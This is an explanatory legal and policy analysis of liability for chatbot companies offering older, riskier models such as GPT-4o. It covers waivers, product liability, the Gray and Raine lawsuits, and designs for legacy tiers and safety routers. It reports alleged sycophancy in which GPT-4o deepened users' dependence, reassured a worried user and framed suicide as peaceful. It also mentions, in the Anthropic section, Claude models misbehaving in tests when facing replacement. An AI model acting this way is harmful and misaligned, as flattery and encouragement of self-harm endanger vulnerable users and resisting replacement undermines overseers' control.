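| The service is very important, often a necessity | Yes | Doubtful, if a newer model is available |
| It is open to anyone who meets set standards | Yes | Yes, to anyone who pays |
| The seller has much more bargaining power | Yes | Partly, since users can't negotiate but can leave |
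| The form is standard, and customers can't pay more for protection from negligence | Yes | Yes, although they can choose a safer model |
| The customer is under the seller's control | Yes | Mostly no, though illness or attachment can make it hard to stop |

A court could reasonably enforce the waiver or reject it. I think the company has the better argument if users can switch to the safer model with one click, because the older chatbot is then an optional risk, more like skydiving than hospital care. The argument would be weaker if the company made everyone sign the same waiver to use ChatGPT at all.

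In California, even a valid release generally can't excuse future gross negligence, which means a failure to take even slight care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. The state's Supreme Court held this in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), where a mother had signed a release before her disabled daughter drowned at a city summer camp. A California statute also voids contracts that excuse a person's own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law.

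These limits also affect OpenAI's ordinary terms of use. The terms cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, which is $240 for a year of ChatGPT Plus. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that such caps can't limit damages for wilful injury. The terms also send most American users' disputes to private arbitration unless the users opt out, so agreeing to them can affect where a claim is heard even if it doesn't defeat the claim.

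### Why a defective product is different

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The California Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit its user in the head. The court wanted manufacturers to pay for such injuries because the people who suffer them can't protect themselves.

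The rule would achieve little if every manufacturer could escape it by adding a disclaimer to the sales contract. A year later, in a case about a new Ford whose brakes had failed, the court held that the dealer couldn't use its contract to disclaim strict liability. Most American states now also reject such disclaimers when a product injures a consumer. The buyer usually knows far less than the maker about how the product might fail, and nobody negotiates the terms.

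A buyer's knowledge can still matter. Since 1978, California juries have been able to reduce strict liability awards by the victim's share of the fault. If Ruth, the lonely bookkeeper, suffered $1 million in losses and a jury found her 30% at fault, she would get $700,000.

All this helps chatbot users only if a chatbot is a product, which is one of the main disputes. Strict liability doesn't normally apply to services. In 2008 a California court refused to apply it to a gym member hurt on an exercise machine, because she had mainly bought a fitness service. A ChatGPT subscription could look similar. Courts have also been unwilling to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected the claims of two mushroom hunters who fell badly ill after relying on an encyclopedia.

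The plaintiffs suing OpenAI therefore concentrate on how it designed ChatGPT. In their request to handle the cases together, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), they blame persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy for making users dependent. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling in a suit against Character.AI, treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and its distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to sycophancy, which results from training but harms people through words.

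### What *Gray v. OpenAI* alleges

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly for silly stories and jokes. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*, based on his former partner Megan Jones's account, reports that he told the chatbot he loved it on Valentine's Day 2024, before GPT-4o existed, and it replied that it appreciated him too. By 2025, its reply had changed to "I love you too."

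Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in January 2026. Her complaint alleges that GPT-4o became her son's confidant and a kind of unlicensed therapist, although he was also seeing a human therapist and a psychiatrist, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026). He called the chatbot Juniper, and it called him Seeker. In April 2025 it allegedly agreed that it knew him better than "any other being on the planet".

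When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August, Gordon found it cold and stopped using ChatGPT for several days (Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*). He returned on 12 August and greeted "the old model Juniper". It told him that it had "felt the break" too and that GPT-5 didn't love him the way it did.

On 28 August Gordon asked about Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents had just sued OpenAI over his suicide. ChatGPT first dismissed the story as rumour. When he gave it evidence, it called the death a collapse of every safeguard. Gordon said Raine's chats sounded like his own. ChatGPT replied that this kind of intimacy was "exactly what can go wrong", but insisted that its relationship with Gordon was different and said it was aware of the danger.

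On 8 October Gordon began a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to 289 pages. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT presented death as peaceful and turned his favourite childhood book, *Goodnight Moon*, into a "suicide lullaby". According to Futurism, ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline only once. Gordon died by suicide, and his body was found on 2 November. He had left notes asking his family to read the conversation.

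Gray's claims include wrongful death, product liability, failure to warn and encouragement of suicide, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. She wants punitive damages, prominent warnings about psychological risks, and a system that ends conversations about suicide and alerts an emergency contact. OpenAI called the death "a very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people to real-world support, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

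### Was Gordon paying, and what did he know?

None of these accounts of the complaint mentions a subscription, but OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only to paying users. If Gordon was talking to it in ChatGPT on 12 August, he was almost certainly on a paid plan. The complaint alleges that users like him "were not told" how GPT-4o had changed or how the changes might affect its answers. The accounts also don't describe any warning when the model returned.

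If that is right, Gordon's subscription shows that he had access to GPT-4o and his messages show that he wanted it, but neither shows that he accepted a risk of being drawn towards suicide. The conversation about Raine could help OpenAI more, because it suggests that Gordon had seen the danger and noticed the resemblance to his own chats. A jury might reduce an award for that reason.

The same conversation also helps Gray, because a man worried about the chatbot asked it about his worries and got reassurance. Unlike a ladder, a chatbot can undercut its warning label by telling a user that it understands him. If a company's chatbot talks users out of their worries, the company will struggle to argue that those users fully appreciated the risk.

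### Why bringing GPT-4o back may count against OpenAI

A company that sells a product without knowing its faults is in a better legal position than one that learns of them, withdraws the product and then sells it again. Before OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it had admitted that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and had said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. On 26 August 2025, about two weeks after GPT-4o's return, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 also gave fewer bad answers in mental health emergencies, but it kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers. Gray can use this history in several ways.

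The history matters first to the claim that GPT-4o's design was defective. In California, a plaintiff can show that a product's design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers whether a safer design was feasible. Manufacturers often argue that the proposed alternative would not have worked, but OpenAI was already running GPT-5 for hundreds of millions of people. It would have to argue instead that GPT-5 lacked something valuable, and its best evidence would be the users who begged for GPT-4o.

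OpenAI's knowledge also matters to the claim that it failed to warn users, since a manufacturer has to warn only about risks it knew or could have known about. It also matters to punitive damages, which California allows only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Restoring a popular model after complaints falls far short of that standard by itself, but internal records showing that managers expected serious injuries and restored it anyway might meet it.

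The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents other plaintiffs, goes further. Its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) alleges, though no court has found, that OpenAI knew the model was particularly dangerous "from the very beginning".

OpenAI has a serious defense because it restored GPT-4o at adults' request and added a safety router that autumn. But the router helps OpenAI only if it worked, and a single mention of a hotline in 289 pages suggests that it may not have worked for Gordon. OpenAI can also argue that his death had other causes, since he was struggling after a long relationship ended. Gray has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause, but it doesn't have to be the only one.

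The jury might also hear about OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Courts usually exclude later safety improvements as evidence of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But the California Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, so the retirement could be evidence on Gray's product claims.

### OpenAI's terms-of-use defence in *Raine*

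In November 2025, OpenAI answered the lawsuit brought by Adam Raine's family, arguing that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

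Users don't accept a product's risks by breaking its rules. They can read a rule against discussing self-harm without learning that the model might encourage them to harm themselves if they do discuss it. Such a rule would also be a poor defense against liability, because the users who most need protection would lose it as soon as they mentioned self-harm.

Misuse can defeat a product claim, but generally only when the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent each week makes it very hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. The argument about Adam's age is also weak. A company that offers a free homework tool to the public can expect teenagers to use it, and California generally lets minors cancel contracts.

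OpenAI's other arguments are stronger, and neither depends on the terms of use. If ChatGPT did direct Adam to help more than 100 times, a jury could find that it gave him useful warnings, although the Raines allege that it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him instructions. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death. Gordon was an adult, so the rule about age wouldn't help OpenAI against his mother.

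### Where the cases stood in December 2026

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered 12 lawsuits to proceed together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. They include suits by Gray, the Raines and the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. The Wall Street Journal's count of 13 probably includes a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the judge left out for the time being because the court had no sign that anyone had given proper notice.

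Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the Adams estate opposed it. The order paused all the cases, including theirs, until a trial judge took over. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the order as a turning point for AI litigation. It is one in scale, but the judge decided only that the cases have enough in common to be coordinated, and the proceeding's title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

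At least two of the plaintiffs, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, paid for ChatGPT Plus, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025) and *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025). They say ChatGPT drew them into delusions in the spring of 2025, when GPT-4o was still the default, so their cases are about paying for ChatGPT and not about choosing an older model. Gray's case is the better test of the paid tier.

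By May 2026, courts were still working through the threshold questions in AI cases, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs or groups of plaintiffs filed complaints against the company in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026) brought three of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A user's waiver couldn't stop the states' suits, because the states aren't parties to it.

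According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were still learning in November whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have decided by early December whether GPT-4o was defective.

### Ruth signs a warning about delusion

Suppose Ruth lives in California and wants an older model in January 2027. The company shows her this:

> This model can strengthen false beliefs. Some users have lost touch with reality and needed hospital care. Anyone who has ever had psychosis or mania should not use it. I understand this risk and give up my right to sue, even if the company's negligence causes me this harm.

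Ruth reads the waiver, understands it and signs. By June she believes that the model is passing on messages from her dead father. She gives away $40,000 on its advice, loses her job and spends three weeks in hospital.

Her claims might resemble those of Michael Lines, who says GPT-4o fed his delusions. Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also alleges unfair business practices and negligent undertaking, which means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly. The table shows how Ruth's signature would likely affect these claims and a few others.

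| Claim | Likely effect of the signature | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Much weaker | She got a clear warning about this harm |
| Negligent failure to warn | Much weaker | She got the warning and also signed the release |
| Negligent design | Weaker, perhaps defeated | The release covers it if it survives *Tunkl* |
| Strict liability, defective design | Mostly intact | A consumer can't sign it away, but a jury may reduce the award |
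| Negligent undertaking | Uncertain | The release may cover it, unless the company promised her a working safety router |
| Gross negligence | Intact | A release can't excuse it |
| Fraud or deceptive practices | Intact if the company hid or misstated the risk | She can't accept a risk that the company lied about |
| Breach of California's crisis protocol law | Intact, if she was suicidal and the company broke the law | A contract can't excuse breaking the law |

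The warning protects the company more than the release does. Even if Ruth had never waived any rights, the warning would give the company a good defense against the claim that it failed to warn her. The release adds protection mainly against a claim of negligent design. But a warning doesn't excuse a bad design if the company could have fixed the danger without spoiling the product. If a cheap change would have stopped the model from endorsing messages from the dead while leaving it just as warm, Ruth's strongest claim is still about the design.

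Small changes in the facts could matter a lot. If the company's own tests showed that the model endorsed delusions in half of long conversations, the mild phrase "can strengthen false beliefs" might be misleading. If Ruth attempted suicide instead, the company would have to argue that its warning about delusion also covered this different harm. And if the company asked her to sign again in May, when she was already ill, she could try to have the second agreement set aside by arguing that she was of unsound mind.

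If Ruth died, her family could bring a wrongful death claim for their own loss and a survival action, which continues the claim she could have brought herself. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) includes both. Ruth's sister never signed anything, but California courts have held that a valid release by the person who died can also defeat the relatives' claim for ordinary negligence. The release wouldn't bind an unrelated person Ruth injured while deluded.

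### If Ruth lived in Leeds or Lyon

British law would give the signature less weight. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use a contract or notice to exclude liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The Act adds that people don't voluntarily accept a risk merely because they agreed to such a term or knew about it. Ruth's release would therefore lose most of its effect, and a court wouldn't need to consider the six signs in *Tunkl*. The warning could still matter, because it might lead a court to find that the company had taken reasonable care or that Ruth was partly at fault. A 1987 British law also prevents companies from excluding liability for defective products by contract, but it is unclear whether that law covers software supplied online.

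The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't cover the GPT-4o that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February. A company that launched a riskier tier in France in 2027 could still ask Ruth to sign the form, but she would keep her right to compensation for harm caused by a defect.

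## Which designs for a riskier tier have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Companies, campaigners and journalists have tried or suggested at least six designs: a paid legacy option, a paid add-on with a frozen model, a safety router inside the chosen model, a free opt-in with a risk warning, access for existing users only, and retirement with long notice. A free opt-in with a good warning would produce the best consent, while retirement with long notice would limit exposure the most. Neither helps a user in an immediate crisis, which is the purpose of the safety router. A provider could combine most of the six.

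### The Legacy Tier proposal

OpenAI used the simplest design when it offered GPT-4o to anyone on a paid plan. In May 2026, three months after the model's retirement, the #Keep4o Community proposed a more elaborate design called a Legacy Tier. Plus and Pro subscribers would pay an unspecified extra fee to use GPT-4o. The suggested daily limits are 50,000 tokens on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one, with an on-screen counter. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI would never update the model, and developers would keep their access to it.

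The campaigners argue that the tier would pay for itself. They say it would bring in fees and keep customers who might otherwise cancel, while a model that never changes would need no more training and the daily limit would control computing costs. They asked for a written reply within three weeks, but 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded.

The proposal is a sensible way to cover the cost of running an old model, but it does little about the danger. None of its four points includes a risk warning, a check on how users are doing or help for people who want to stop. The campaigners count keeping customers as a benefit, but it also gives the company less reason to help them leave.

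### How the safety router worked

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's router would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. The router was existing software that chose between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's tests suggested that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

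Users noticed the switching in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router switched models only temporarily, one message at a time. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o might get one reply from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o again. On 3 October OpenAI began sending GPT-4o users' sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had trained to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did.

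One objection was to the router's scope. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had first described a safeguard for acute distress, whereas Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics". If Ruth mentioned her father's funeral, a different model might write the next reply, even though she was only sad. The wider scope could cover a user in a manic episode who feels wonderful and shows no distress, but it also interrupts many more healthy people.

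Users had a stronger case against the secrecy. Altman had said in August that ChatGPT would start to display which model was in use, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Yet users had to ask ChatGPT to find out whether the router had switched models. The #Keep4o Community describes a case in which the screen still displayed "ChatGPT 4o" while the data attached to the reply indicated automatic selection. Users also could not turn the router off, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

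OpenAI's safety router affected GPT-5 users as well as GPT-4o's supporters. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an investigation by the user lex-au, found that the router diverted messages meant for GPT-5 to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. In the campaigners' survey, 94% of respondents reported less trust in the platform and 86% felt monitored or censored. A visible notice beside each rerouted reply would have addressed the complaint about secrecy without weakening the safeguard.

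### Freezing a model with known faults

The Legacy Tier would leave GPT-4o unchanged because, in the campaigners' words, users are paying for "the model they know and trust". With a fixed model, users would consent to one version, test results would stay valid, and no update could make the model more flattering. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* list similarly defines a legacy model as one that will receive no more updates.

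But a frozen model also keeps its faults. If OpenAI had frozen GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, its users would have been stuck with that month's sycophantic update. A company that sells access to a frozen model should still reserve the right to fix dangerous faults.

It also isn't obvious which version of GPT-4o to freeze. Wu notes that OpenAI released its most recent fixed copy in November 2024 and kept changing the version in ChatGPT after that.

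One compromise is to freeze the model and change only what surrounds it, such as the router, the break reminders and the standing instructions. This can work for crises, because a router can send those conversations to another model. It works badly for sycophancy, which can affect almost any reply. If a router caught all of it, Ruth might rarely get to talk to the old model. Users may also reject the distinction between the model and what surrounds it. Wu classified 4,540 posts as mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions, and these often described a model that had become more rigid or less capable.

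A company could also repair the model in dated versions, releasing the repaired version beside the old one, explaining the change and withdrawing the old one a month later. Users could then find out whether the repair had made the model less warm, and object while the company could still restore that warmth. If the fault might get someone killed, a month is too long, and the company should move everyone to the repaired version immediately and tell them.

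### What Anthropic kept, and why

The campaigners cite Anthropic as a company that treats old models better. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available on its website to all paid subscribers. Developers can also apply to use it.

Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping Opus 3 available after its retirement. Many users and researchers found the model unusually compelling, and it was the company's best-aligned model when it was released in March 2024. Anthropic is also unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally, so it interviews them before retirement. Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also cites safety, because some Claude models misbehaved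 in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

Opus 3 is an exception, though. Anthropic makes no promise to do the same for other models, and says its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from Claude's model menu on 16 January, according to its release notes. Users of a later model, Sonnet 4.5, petitioned for permanent access to it, even behind a paid tier, in *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status*. Anthropic retired that model for developers on 30 November. The Keep4o campaigners credit Anthropic with delaying this retirement in response to demand, but no delay appears in Anthropic's own list.

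Anthropic's example is therefore a weak precedent for selling a riskier model. The company kept Opus 3 because it valued the model, and didn't argue that adults should be free to accept its dangers. Neither announcement compares how Opus 3 and newer models handle users in crisis. Opus 3 dates from early 2024 and may well be worse at this, which would make it a riskier tier in practice, though Anthropic doesn't call it one.

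A company can also preserve a model without letting the public use it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights harms nobody, and the company can bring the model back later or let researchers study it. In July 2026, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked OpenAI to promise not to delete GPT-4o, according to 量子位.

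That was the coalition's fallback. The coalition mainly wanted OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, arguing that OpenAI's August 2024 system card had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings don't cover flattery or failures to notice a user in crisis, and they predate the March version by seven months. The fallback would satisfy historians and many researchers with little downside, but it wouldn't help Ruth, who wants to talk to the model in the evening.

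### Existing users, opt-ins and notice periods

A company can easily close a model to new users, as Replika's partial return showed. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would withdraw Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Copilot, its programming assistant, but keep it for individual subscribers on annual plans so that they would still have a Sonnet model.

A free opt-in with a serious risk warning seems to be untested. The nearest thing at OpenAI is a setting that lets an organisation's administrators turn on older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. But the administrator decides for everyone, and the instructions contain no warning about risk.

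Days after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, the journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer that AI companies should give users at least several months to move to another model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. The dates that OpenAI and Anthropic have published show how much notice periods vary.

| Model | Where | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | 189 days |
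| GPT-4o, last general-purpose versions | OpenAI's API | 92 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 90 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 61 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 30 days |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 15 days |

The model with the most attached users got the shortest notice. OpenAI said that organisations that had built it into Custom GPTs got seven weeks more than individuals. In its announcement, OpenAI did not cite danger to users, which would have been a good reason to hurry. Its policy for developers allows faster retirement on safety grounds.

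Giving long notice before withdrawing a dangerous model causes harm because people keep using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model causes four more serious injuries a year per 1,000 users than the default does, and that withdrawing it suddenly causes two injuries per 1,000 users. Six months' notice would then cause two extra injuries per 1,000 users and prevent at most two. If notice prevents only half of the injuries from sudden withdrawal, more than three months' notice does more harm than good. A provider can reduce the harm during the notice period by closing the model to new users on the first day and keeping the router on until the model is withdrawn.

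### Comparing the six designs

In this table, "good" always means good for the people at risk. Each row rates a design on its own, except the router row, which describes OpenAI's paid tier from autumn 2025.

| Design | Quality of consent | Exposure of vulnerable users | Incentive to profit from dependence | Harm to others | Support for users | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid legacy option | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
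| Legacy Tier | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Paid option with router | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Free opt-in with warning | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Existing users only | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Retirement with long notice | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |

The free opt-in does best on consent because its warning names the risks, and the company can add a question to check that people have understood them. Users of the Legacy Tier would agree to one fixed version, which has some value as consent, but nobody would tell them about its dangers. Paying a fee or having a long history with a model shows only that someone wants it. OpenAI's router didn't improve consent, because users couldn't easily tell which replies came from the model they had chosen. Telling people when a model will be retired doesn't get their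 consent to its risks.

Free access would expose the largest number of vulnerable people, since those who badly want the model may click past any warning. A fee probably means fewer vulnerable users, but they would make up a larger share of those who remain, so the paid designs are rated only "fair". The router sends some of the worst conversations to another model, but not reliably enough to earn a better rating. Limiting access to existing users prevents anyone new from growing attached, although those who stay longest are likely to be the most dependent. Retiring the model ends the exposure.

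The ordinary paid option rates fair on incentives, with or without a router, because a flat fee doesn't reward longer chats. Paid access for existing users rates fair for the same reason. The Legacy Tier is worse because all its revenue would come from people attached to one old model, and the heaviest users would pay the most. A free opt-in rates good because it brings in no fees, but it would lose that rating if the company sold advertising in the chats. A retirement date ends the income.

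The four designs that rely on payment, a warning or long familiarity do little to prevent harm to others, because none of these protects someone like a deluded user's mother. The router can respond to signs of psychosis whether or not the user has agreed to be routed, but it will miss some cases. Retirement with long notice leaves other people at risk until the model's last day.

Those four designs also include no support. The router gives someone in crisis a reply from a model that handles crises better, but some users avoided the subject because of the router. Long notice gives people time to adjust, and a company can add practical advice, as Anthropic does for users adjusting to a new model's character. Neither the router nor long notice is as good as a person checking in on someone, so neither rates above fair.

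Most of the designs get a fair rating for exit because users can switch to the default model at any time but get no help doing so. Retirement is better because everyone knows the date and can prepare.

The designs have different weaknesses, so combining them can work better than using any one alone. For example, a company could admit only existing users, show them a clear warning, tell them whenever the router redirects a request, and publish an end date. The company would still have to decide what to charge.

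### Separating the price from the risk

The price of a riskier tier covers computing costs and also limits who can use it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who suggested putting GPT-4o behind a $10,000 monthly subscription to "See how bad people need it." The subscribers would be people who are rich or desperate, and being either wouldn't make the model safer for them. A provider could instead charge only what the model costs to run and use other rules to control the risk.

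Suppose an old model costs $200,000 a month to keep running, plus $2 for each user (both numbers are invented). With 50,000 users, that is $6 each. A company that charges $20 makes a profit of $700,000 a month. If it sold at cost, it would give up that profit but would have none to protect when users wanted to leave. Each user would save $14 a month, but the lower price would attract more people, so selling at cost makes sense only if something else limits entry.

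The price would also have to rise as people left. The monthly cost is $42 each with 5,000 users and $402 each with 500, so the most attached users would end up paying the most. The company could avoid this by holding the price at $6 until a fixed end date, but with 5,000 users left it would lose $180,000 a month.

A cap on use limits how much of someone's day the model can take up. The Legacy Tier's token limits are meant to save computing, and they would be an unreliable safeguard. The proposal doesn't specify how tokens are counted. If each word counts once, 50,000 tokens is about 37,500 words, which would take more than two and a half hours just to read, so Ruth would never reach the limit in her hour in the evening. But a chatbot generally processes the whole conversation again before each reply. If that counts too, and each exchange adds 300 tokens, she would have to stop after 17 exchanges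 in one conversation instead of 166.

The premium allowance is a bigger problem, because it lets the heaviest users pay to exceed the basic limit. A protective cap would be the same for everyone and would limit time, perhaps to an hour a day. The provider would lose the premium fees but save on computing. The cap could hurt users more than the provider, since someone might reach it in the middle of a terrible night. The company should therefore switch users to the default model when the hour is up instead of just closing the chat. It could also let people use their seven hours at any time during the week, which would suit a novelist with a free Saturday but would also let someone spend all seven with the model in a single night.
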